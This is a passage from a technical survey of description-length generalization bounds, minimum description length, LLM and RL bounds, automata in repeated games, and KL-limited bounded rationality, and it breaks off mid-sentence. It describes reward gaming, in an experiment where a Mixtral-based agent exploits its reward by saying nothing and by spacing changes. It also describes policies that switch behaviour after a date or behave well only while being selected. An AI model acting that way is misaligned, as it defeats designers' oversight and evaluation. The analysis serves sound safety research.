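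*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the next step as dividing δ, the total probability of failure we are willing to accept, unevenly among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis whose program is L bits long gets a share of δ × 2^−L. These shares add up to at most δ if no program is the beginning of another. Shalev-Shwartz proves this in a lecture by imagining a coin tossed until the tosses spell out a complete program. A given program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, and the probabilities of different outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

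Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^−L and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

A hypothesis that makes no training errors has a better guarantee. If its true error is above ε, it gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most e^(−mε). As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows, the same division of the budget then gives

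true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If some rule produces all the correct answers, the shortest hypothesis without training errors is at most as long as that rule. The rule's length therefore bounds the learner's error, even if the learner never finds the rule.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that theorems of this kind come surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, provided that "simple" means "having a short description". But the proof works for any code chosen before seeing the data. The bound is still valid on the contrived machine from the first section, where the input 0 starts a powerful agent, which therefore has L = 1. It is also valid if the code gives short names to hypotheses that turn out to be useless, but then it is too weak to be of interest. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain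 Generalization* (2022) uses the weights of the universal prior but replaces the length of the shortest program with the length of an actual compressed file, which can only make the bound weaker.

### Policies as hypotheses

For an agent, the hypotheses are policies and the samples are independent episodes. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applies this idea to robot controllers, with example environments in place of training examples. If each episode ends in a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's expected score on new episodes is at least its training average minus √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

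Observations within an episode may depend on each other and on the agent's actions, but each episode counts as only one sample. L is the length of the initial program, so the agent may store any amount of data during an episode if it clears that data before the next one. The table gives the gap for δ = 0.01.

| Length of policy | Gap after 100,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
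| 100 bits | 0.019 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.059 | 140,000 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.59 | 14 million |
| 8 billion bits (1 gigabyte) | above 1, so no guarantee | 1.1 × 10^12 |

A 1,000-bit policy that averages 0.90 in training will therefore average at least 0.84 on new episodes, unless the training sample is among the 1% for which the bound fails. The bound does not depend on running time, so the guarantee is the same for slow and fast policies.

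If designers can test the finished policy on fresh episodes, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and 921 episodes are enough for a gap of 0.05, whatever the policy's length. The Occam bound is useful when all the data went into choosing the policy. It also helps explain why learning from data works at all.

### Minimum description length

The Occam bound limits the error of a hypothesis no matter how the learner chose it. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a rule for choosing a hypothesis. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the two-part form of the rule, which selects the model M that minimizes L(M) + L(D | M). Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data D using the model.

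Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome that has probability p under the model.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | about 10 | 469 | 479 |
| Copy of all 1,000 tosses | about 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second model encodes each head in 0.15 bits and each tail in 3.32 bits. MDL selects this model, which leaves out the order of the tosses. The order would not help predict the next toss.

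The same calculation works for visual puzzles. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) encodes a puzzle from ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another. A nearly empty model takes 17.9 bits and leaves 12,359.0 bits of data, with each example counted ten times. A model that captures the rule takes 127.4 bits and leaves 1,711.3 bits of data. The output grids then add no bits, because the model and the input grids determine them.

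Prequential coding also measures description length, but without writing down a model. The learner encodes each observation with the model it has learned from the earlier ones, then updates the model. The receiver repeats the same updates, so it can decode everything. A learner that improves quickly produces a short code.

### When MDL learns slowly or not at all

MDL predicts with one hypothesis, while a Bayesian mixture such as Solomonoff's averages the forecasts of all of them. This can make a large difference when observations arrive one at a time. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that MDL's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true hypothesis is among the candidates. But MDL's bound on total error is exponentially larger than the mixture's. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of w, *Convergence of Discrete MDL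 for Sequential Prediction* gives bounds on the order of 1/w for MDL and ln(1/w) for the mixture. For a 20-bit hypothesis, these are about a million and 14.

Suppose there are 1,024 rules whose weights are almost equal but decrease slightly from each rule to the next. Rule 1 predicts a 1 at step 1 and 0s everywhere else, rule 2 predicts a 1 at step 2 and 0s elsewhere, and so on, except that the last rule always predicts 0. The true sequence is all 0s. MDL uses rule 1 at step 1 and is wrong, then uses rule 2 at step 2 and is wrong again, and makes 1,023 errors before it reaches the last rule. The mixture predicts whatever the weighted majority of rules predicts, which is 0 at nearly every step, so it makes at most one error.

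*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that the exponential bound can be sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with some fixed bias. But when the data are independent and the hypotheses form a continuous range, MDL can do about as well as the mixture under reasonable assumptions.

MDL may never find the best hypothesis if none of the candidates is true. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) credits this result to Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*. The result also covers Bayesian inference, so averaging over hypotheses does not solve the problem.

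For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are easy and every rule gets them right. On the hard ones, a good 10-bit rule is wrong 40% of the time, while infinitely many other rules guess at random. The good rule is wrong on 20% of all questions and the others on 25%. MDL treats a rule's errors as noise that is equally likely on every question, but here the errors all fall on the hard ones.

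With the good rule, encoding the answers takes 722 bits, and the total including the rule is 732. But there are so many random rules that one about 520 bits long probably gets all 500 hard questions right by luck, and its length is nearly the whole total. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, which gets 25% of new questions wrong. More data does not help, because both totals grow in proportion.

The Occam bound holds whether or not any hypothesis is true. For δ = 0.01, it limits the good rule's error to 0.28 and the lucky rule's to 0.43, so it favors the good rule here. It penalizes length more than MDL does when there are many examples.

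Grünwald and van Ommen later found the same failure in linear regression. They also showed that with a finite number of models, MDL eventually picks the best one but may pick arbitrarily bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Their remedy, the "Safe Bayesian" algorithm, gives each observation less weight and uses the data to set that weight. If each observation in the example gets half weight, the total is 371 bits for the good rule and still 520 for the lucky one.

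### Bounds for language models

A language model with a billion parameters is a very long hypothesis, and for years the Occam bound gave no guarantee for such models that was better than random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first guarantees that were better in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated whole documents as samples because the tokens within a document depend on each other. To keep the description short, they trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters by adjusting a much shorter list of numbers, which a fixed random procedure expanded into changes to the weights.

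Under the resulting bound, the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Compression damaged the model so much that it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same model with ordinary training wrote reasonable sentences but got no useful bound.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens as samples instead, giving them 1.2 trillion samples. They could then use ordinary models and store each parameter in 2 bits. The bound on the error rate of the top guess was 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B. The bound is higher for the larger model because its description is longer.

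To allow for dependence between tokens, the proof is based on what else could have followed each passage in the data, so the guarantee covers new continuations of those passages but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many continuations are possible at most points in a text, so a model can't do well on new ones through memorization alone. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates closely with the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

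Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Its main term is proportional to the model's bits per training token rather than the square root of that ratio, which helps when the ratio is well below 1. In their example, a model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter has 0.15 bits per token. The bound on the gap is then about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2, compared with a loss of about 11 for random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

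*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter way to describe a trained model. A student model generates possible training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data picks which ones the student trains on. The description records only these choices, and anyone who also knows the student's starting point and random seed can repeat the training without the teacher. When the two models nearly agree, each choice takes few bits, so the total length depends on how much the student learns rather than on how many parameters it has.

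For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes roughly 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds are better than those for a hypothetical model whose parameters could be compressed to 4 bits each without hurting its performance. Larger models also needed fewer total bits to reach the same loss, so the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to description length. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, then worsened because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

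The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without writing out the description, because finding the teacher's choices among the student's texts can take exponential time.

### A guarantee for trained agents

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the Occam bound to models that learn from rewards. They start with Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and leave its weights unchanged. They first train a large add-on by rewarding correct answers, then train a much smaller one, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the result. Rounding each number to one of five values and compressing the list gives a description of between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

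A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its score on a task can vary. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the random numbers as part of the task. With the task and the random numbers fixed, the add-on determines the answer, so the usual proof applies. The proof also covers tasks with several steps, such as those in one of the four domains, where the model could query a database for up to five turns before answering.

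In mathematics, the add-on takes 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 problems, so the Occam bound gives a gap of 0.077 for δ = 0.05. Allowing for the random answers and for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the problems raises the gap to about 0.11. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

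The whole agent is far longer than 8,000 bits, but the bound counts only the add-on because the original model is part of the reference machine, like the library in the first section. This is valid if the original model is independent of the sample. If the model had already trained on some of the same problems, the code would not have been fixed before the data, and the proof would fail. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public collections of problems. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on what the agent learned from the sample, which is a much weaker condition than a limit on the agent's size.

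### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, use description length as the goal of learning instead of as a check on the result. Their system, CompressARC, is given only the puzzle it has to solve. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, which can be filled in any way. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest program fills it in correctly, because applying the hidden rule once more takes fewer bits than describing an exception.

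Searching all programs would take too long, so Liao and Gu fix a program template. It contains a small neural network and two strings of random-looking bits, one supplying the network's input and the other correcting its output. The better the network captures the puzzle, the shorter these strings can be. Their expected lengths change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can reduce them.

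CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, using 76,000 parameters and about 20 minutes per puzzle. A conventional network trained only on each puzzle's examples solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. Systems based on large language models had already reached 87.5% on the benchmark, but they used far more data.

The Occam bound can't explain this success. For a 100-bit rule and three examples, it allows a gap of about 3.5, although the gap can't exceed 1. CompressARC works because short descriptions happen to be a good guide to the puzzles people design. Liao and Gu also built in a lot of knowledge. For example, the network treats rotated or recolored versions of a puzzle alike, and they used the training puzzles to improve its design. The quantity CompressARC minimizes counts the length of the two strings and treats the length of the rest of the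 program as a constant.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are training objectives for Transformers, the standard design for language models, that lead to the best possible compression of any data, up to a constant, as computing resources grow. These objectives may be hard to optimize, because finding the shortest hypothesis is difficult in general.

### Description length for observers with limited time

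MDL divides a description into a model and what remains random given the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that this division depends on how much computing the observer can do. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) states their definition compactly. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, find the one that minimizes

length of P + expected number of bits to encode the data using P.

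The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with that time limit can learn. The second term measures what looks random to that observer. In the example with 1,000 coin tosses, the epiplexity is about 10 bits and the apparent randomness 469 bits.

Suppose a cipher stretches a random 256-bit key into a million bits. A program that encodes the output has to work for any key, so it can't contain the right one. With unlimited time, it can find the key and encode the data in about 256 bits. Within a realistic time limit, no program does noticeably better than treating every bit as a coin toss, so the data's apparent randomness is a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

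A time limit can also increase how much an observer has to learn. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, and an observer with enough time can predict the grid by running them. One with less time has to learn how gliders and other patterns move and collide. The best program for this observer can be much longer than the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, whose trained network is large even though it reached superhuman play using only the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm. A small size limit may therefore prevent an agent with little time to compute from doing well, even in a world with very simple laws.

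Qiu and colleagues used their method for describing trained models to estimate how much structure models learn from 5 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Models learned little structure from random strings or endlessly repeating strings, more from images, and the most from text. This may help explain why training on text is so useful for other tasks. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns and does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular new task.

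### Where the guarantee stops

The Occam bound covers new episodes from the same source as the training episodes. A delivery robot that trained in summer may fail on ice, however short its program. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an add-on trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's accuracy. They could calculate this only because they had new problems with known answers.

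A short program can also change its behavior on purpose. An instruction to do something else from next January might add 30 bits to a 1,000-bit policy. This raises the gap after 100,000 episodes from 0.0591 to 0.0599, and the policy's scores before January stay exactly the same. (Programs that behave well only while designers are selecting them work in a similar way.)

Episodes that depend on each other provide less information than the same number of independent episodes. If 100,000 deliveries took place over 100 days, and each day's weather determined how all of that day's deliveries went, there are only 100 independent samples. The gap for a 1,000-bit policy is then 1.87, which guarantees nothing. The same problem arises if the agent carries memory from one episode to the next, or if its actions change the conditions for later episodes.

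Rare disasters are hard to rule out even when every assumption holds. Suppose a 1,000-bit policy caused no disaster in 100,000 training episodes. The stronger bound for hypotheses without training errors still allows a disaster in 0.7% of episodes, or about 700 in the next 100,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 700 million episodes without a disaster. Testing a finished policy on fresh episodes takes fewer, but still about 4.6 million.

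These figures apply only if the score records disasters. If the robot's score depends only on delivery speed, the bound guarantees quick deliveries but does not limit how many pedestrians the robot knocks over.

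## Players and decision-makers of limited complexity

The Occam bound assumes that an agent's episodes come from a fixed source. In a game, the other player can adapt to the agent, so a limit on one player's size changes what the other should do. Economists have studied this since the 1980s by modeling players as simple machines and counting their internal states. A second model of bounded rationality penalizes a decision-maker for each bit by which its behavior departs from a default, and sets no limit on size. Unlike bounded optimality, neither model counts running time.

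### A game with a known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the players know that they will play N = 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, works back to the first round. The players get 100 points each, although they could have had 300 each by cooperating. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition,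 and Automata* that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round.

That result allows players to use any strategy, including a lookup table with a response to each of the 2^100 − 1 possible series of moves by the other player. Now suppose each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. The machine's size is its number of states. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it needs two states.

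The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 points. A machine that does this has to track the round with its own state, because the other player cooperates every time. If it entered the same state twice while cooperating, it would repeat the same loop forever and never defect, so it needs 99 cooperating states and a defecting one. A machine with fewer than 100 states can't earn more than 300 points against tit-for-tat. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players have *k* states, with 2 ≤ *k* < N, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* reports.

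| First player (states) | Second player (states) | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (2) | Tit-for-tat (2) | 300 | 300 |
| Tit-for-tat (2) | Cooperate 99 times, then defect (100) | 297 | 301 |
| Tit-for-tat (2) | Always defect (1) | 99 | 103 |
| Always defect (1) | Always defect (1) | 100 | 100 |

The last row is also an equilibrium, because the best reply to a machine that always defects is to defect. The size limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

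The second row shows what can happen when using memory lowers only one player's payoff. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which that player plays tit-for-tat, while the other defects in the last round. The larger machine gains 1 point because it can count rounds, and the smaller one loses 3.

### Machines large enough to count

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) proved that players can also cooperate when their machines have far more than N states, where N is the number of rounds. For every whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between N^(1/*k*) and N^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines partly at random and each player's average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, suppose mutual cooperation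 pays 3 points per round and *k* = 10. If a million rounds is long enough, the machines can have anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states, and each player averages at least 2.9 points in that equilibrium.

Such large machines could easily count to a million, so the equilibrium has to use up their states. The course slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline how the computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis did this. Each player opens with a random series of moves, called its business card, and the players then even out any difference in score. After that they cooperate, but at regular intervals each must play back a combination of the two cards. Any mistake leads to defection for the rest of the game. If a card has 15 moves, there are 32,768 possible cards, and a machine needs separate states to remember each one. Even a million states leave only about 30 per card, too few to count to the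 end of a long game.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation of this kind depends on using up the machine's capacity and would collapse under noise. A single misread move would set off permanent defection.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also showed in 1994 how large the machines can get before cooperation fails. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports two thresholds:

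- If both machines have at least 2^(N−1) states, the only equilibrium is defection in every round.
- If at least one machine has fewer than 2^(*c*N) states, where *c* = ε/(12(1 + ε)), and the game is long enough, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − ε.

For ε = 0.1, *c* is about 0.0076. If 10,000 rounds is long enough, one player can have up to 6 × 10^22 states and the other any number. In a game of 100 rounds, the first threshold is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29 states, while the second is below two states and therefore uninformative.

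The same size limits allow many other outcomes. Neyman proves that if the smaller machine's size grows without limit, but more slowly than exponentially in N, then long games have equilibria close to every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least 1. One such pair is 1.5 for the first player and 3.5 for the second, which results when both cooperate in half the rounds and only the first cooperates in the other half. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* treats mutual cooperation as a special case of a general result of this kind.

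### Charging for every state

In the results so far, players can use any number of states up to the limit without penalty. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) assumes instead that if two machines earn the same payoff, players prefer the one with fewer states. The game goes on forever, payoffs are long-run averages, and players may replace their machine at any time. Rubinstein proves that under these conditions the players can't settle into mutual cooperation.

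Two players who use tit-for-tat against each other never enter their defecting states, so each can save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates. Once one of them does this, the other gains by always defecting. Apart from mutual defection, the only stable outcomes are ones where the players take turns exploiting each other and both average more than 1. Equal turns give each player 2 points a round. Because each machine regularly uses its defecting state when the players take turns, it can also punish a player who defects out of turn without needing an extra state.

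The result changes if players choose their machines once, before the game begins. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, study symmetric games with two actions, again with size as a tie-breaker, and find that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players end up with a mixture of either mutual cooperation and mutual defection or the two kinds of exploitation. Lasting cooperation is possible again if the players begin by using the states they need for punishment.

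*Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) calculates how large the penalty per state can be before cooperation breaks down. The paper's machine starts in a defecting state and moves to a cooperating state only if the other player defects too. It returns to the defecting state if the other player defects while it is cooperating. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever. A machine that always cooperates gets nothing against this machine, which never leaves its defecting state. One that always defects alternates between 1 and 4 points, averaging 2.5.

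If each state reduces a machine's payoff by 0.1 points per round, the two-state machine earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the constant defector earns 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4. The two machines earn the same when the deduction is 0.5 points per state, and above that no equilibrium leads to lasting cooperation. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the deduction, and Muhammad and Joseph prove that it is the only one when the deduction exceeds 2 points per state. If players can replace their machines after the first round, both drop the opening state and cooperation ends, as in Rubinstein's model.

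These conclusions depend heavily on the details of the model. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that if memory is costly and players can use mixed automata, which involve random choice, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum can again arise in equilibrium.

### When a larger machine exploits a smaller one

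In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine that always defects gets at least 1 point a round against an opponent of any size, so even a small player can limit its losses. Size can matter more when one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The larger machine wins a point if the coins match, and the smaller one wins a point if they differ. A player that could predict its opponent would win every round.

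The player with the smaller machine can protect itself by choosing a random sequence of moves, one for each of the machine's *k* states, and repeating it forever. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proves that, against this kind of protection, a larger machine with *m* states loses its advantage in the limit if log *m* / *k* shrinks to zero as both machines grow. Even the advantage of a machine with *k*^10 states disappears as *k* grows.

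*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that the larger machine needs about 2^*k* states to predict a smaller one with *k* states. Neyman describes a method that works with slightly more. The larger machine guesses its opponent's next *k* moves at random and plays to match them. If all the guesses are right, the opponent must have entered some state twice, because it has only *k* states. The larger machine also guesses where this loop began. If that is right too, it can repeat its moves from the loop and win every round from then on. If any guess is wrong, it starts again with new ones. For *k* = 10, about one attempt in 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 succeeds.

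### From states to bits

A short program can go through a huge number of states, as the counting agent in the first section does. Writing down the number 100 takes about 7 bits, and extending the game to a billion rounds adds only about 23 more. A limit of 99 states prevents a player from cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting in the 100th, but a realistic limit on program length does not.

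Muhammad and Joseph mention that Megiddo and Wigderson extended the cooperation result in 1986 to Turing machines of restricted size, which are closer to ordinary programs. But a program is too short to count to N only if N has no short description. A number that takes 1,000 bits to describe has about 300 digits, and no game has a number of rounds that large.

Prediction also takes fewer bits than one might expect from the opponent's number of states. Against a 100-state opponent, a program with a source of random numbers can use Neyman's method and store only one guess at a time, which takes about 114 bits. The program would need about 10^32 attempts, so the opponent is protected by the time this takes rather than the memory.

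### Paying to depart from a default

The second model starts from a default policy, which describes what an agent does without deliberating. Ortega and Braun's rule, from *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), lets the agent depart from its default at a price. Let q(x) be the probability of action x under the default, p(x) its probability under the agent's actual policy, and U(x) its utility. The divergence of p from q is

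D = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)), summed over all actions x.

The agent chooses p to maximize its expected utility minus β × D, where β is the price per bit.

To find the best policy, suppose the agent moves a little probability from action y to action x. Its expected utility changes in proportion to U(x) − U(y), and the divergence changes in proportion to log₂(p(x)/q(x)) − log₂(p(y)/q(y)). At the optimum no such move helps, so U(x) − β log₂(p(x)/q(x)) must be the same for every action. Solving for p(x) gives

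p(x) = q(x) × 2^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, with natural logarithms in place of base 2.

Suppose the default is to take a safe action worth 0 points 99% of the time and a risky one worth 10 points 1% of the time. With a penalty of 5 points per bit, the agent takes the risky action 4% of the time. At 2 points per bit it does so 24% of the time, and at 1 point, 91%. As the penalty approaches zero, the agent maximizes utility.

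The divergence D is the extra description length, in average bits per action, from recording the agent's actions with an efficient code for the default instead of one designed for the agent. The default's code uses log₂(1/q(x)) bits for action x. An agent that always takes the same action needs no bits under its own code, so its divergence is the full length of that action's code under the default. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) accordingly treats the divergence as the complexity of the new strategy relative to the old one. If the default is Solomonoff's universal prior, the divergence of a fixed series of actions is roughly its Kolmogorov complexity.

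The formula applies no penalty to the default, however long its program is. If the default already plays chess like a grandmaster, the agent incurs no penalty for that skill. The formula also doesn't include the agent's running time, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* leaves the formula's relation to time and memory for future work.

There is some connection, because an agent can follow the rule by sampling. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that this doesn't require evaluating every action. One method is to draw actions from the default and accept each with probability 2^((U(x) − U_max)/β), where U_max is the highest possible utility. In the example, at 1 point per bit, the agent always accepts the risky action when it is drawn and accepts the safe one with probability 1/1,024, so it needs about 91 draws per decision.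 At 5 points per bit, it needs about 4.

### Policy compression

In policy compression, the default is the agent's own average behavior across all situations. The average divergence from this default then measures how much information the agent's actions carry about its situation. Suppose one of four lights comes on at random, and the agent earns a point for pressing the matching button. Pressing the right button every time takes 2 bits per press. With a budget of 1 bit per press, the best policy is right 81% of the time, and with 0 bits it is right 25% of the time.

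Limiting the number of bits a policy uses per action doesn't limit the length of its program, or vice versa. A patternless table with two possible actions for each of a million situations takes a million bits to store, but uses at most 1 bit per action. The rule "repeat what you see" is a short program, but it uses 1,000 bits per action if each observation consists of 1,000 random bits.

### How little a small divergence restrains

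Designers can also use the divergence as a safety measure, by taking a policy they trust as the default and limiting the agent's divergence from it. This rules out anything the default would never do, since the divergence would then be infinite. But it only weakly restrains actions the default takes rarely. Making an action certain when the default takes it 1% of the time requires a divergence of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and doing the same for a one-in-a-billion action requires about 30 bits. Even a limit of 1 bit lets an agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 7%.

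A limit on the average number of bits per action can still allow such a departure. An agent that takes 1,000 actions and may use an average of 0.01 bits on each has 10 bits in total, enough to raise the probability of one action from 1% to 100%.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when the default is only a model of the policy that designers trust. Developers often fine-tune language models by rewarding good answers and penalizing divergence from the original model, which learned to imitate people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the original model gives it a probability of 1% because the training data was too limited to rule it out. The fine-tuned agent can then take that action at every opportunity, adding 6.6 bits of divergence from the original model each time, although its divergence from the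 person is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff's method to predict what a trusted person would do. Let U be the agent's utility function and E an event that has never happened before. When E occurs, let h be the history so far and let v be any value below the best the agent can expect. Then some policy has an expected value above v, and its total divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

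K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits,

where ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a small constant.

The proof adds a clause to each hypothesis about the person that switches to a policy with a value above v once E has happened. The clause lengthens the hypothesis by at most the number of bits in the formula. If that is 300 bits, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^−300 times the weight of the old one. Because E has never happened, the data fit both hypotheses equally well. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least 2^−300, and the agent can make the switch certain while diverging from the imitator by at most 300 bits, or 0.0003 bits per action over a million actions.

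The length of the training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Designers therefore can't safely raise the budget much as they collect more data.

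The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy fits within a small budget, but not that this policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that near-maximal reward tends to be dangerous when the reward is an imperfect measure of what designers want.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positively another model rated the student's replies. Mixtral was also the default for the teacher, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for each 256-token conversation.

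The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and safely earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

A budget of 10 nats can make something certain if the default gives it a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the silences stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

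The experiment confirms that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%, and no finite budget allows it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

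If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. This rules out anything the person would never do, but a policy with a budget of 6.6 bits can still always take an action that the person takes 1% of the time.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. It may also ask for help very often. A hypothesis joins the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely, including itself. To keep the true hypothesis in the set with 99% probability, α must be below 0.01 times that hypothesis's starting weight. If describing the person takes 1,000 bits, α must be below about 2^−1,006, so at first almost every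 hypothesis of up to 1,000 bits can block an action. The requests become rarer because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but that sum may be very large.

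## How an agent outgrows its initial program

Orseau and Ring's limit of *l* bits applies only to the agent's first program. They note that from the second step on, the environment determines the agent's length. In one of their examples, the utility function counts the live cells on an entire Game of Life grid, so the later "agent" includes the whole environment, even though the first program fits in *l* bits. How far an agent can outgrow its initial program depends mostly on what it takes in from outside.

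### A bound on growth

Take an agent that uses no random numbers, and let s be everything in its memory after t steps. Anyone can reproduce s from the initial program, the inputs so far (including when they arrived), the number t, and a fixed routine that runs the program on the inputs and stops after t steps. Together these make up a program for s, so

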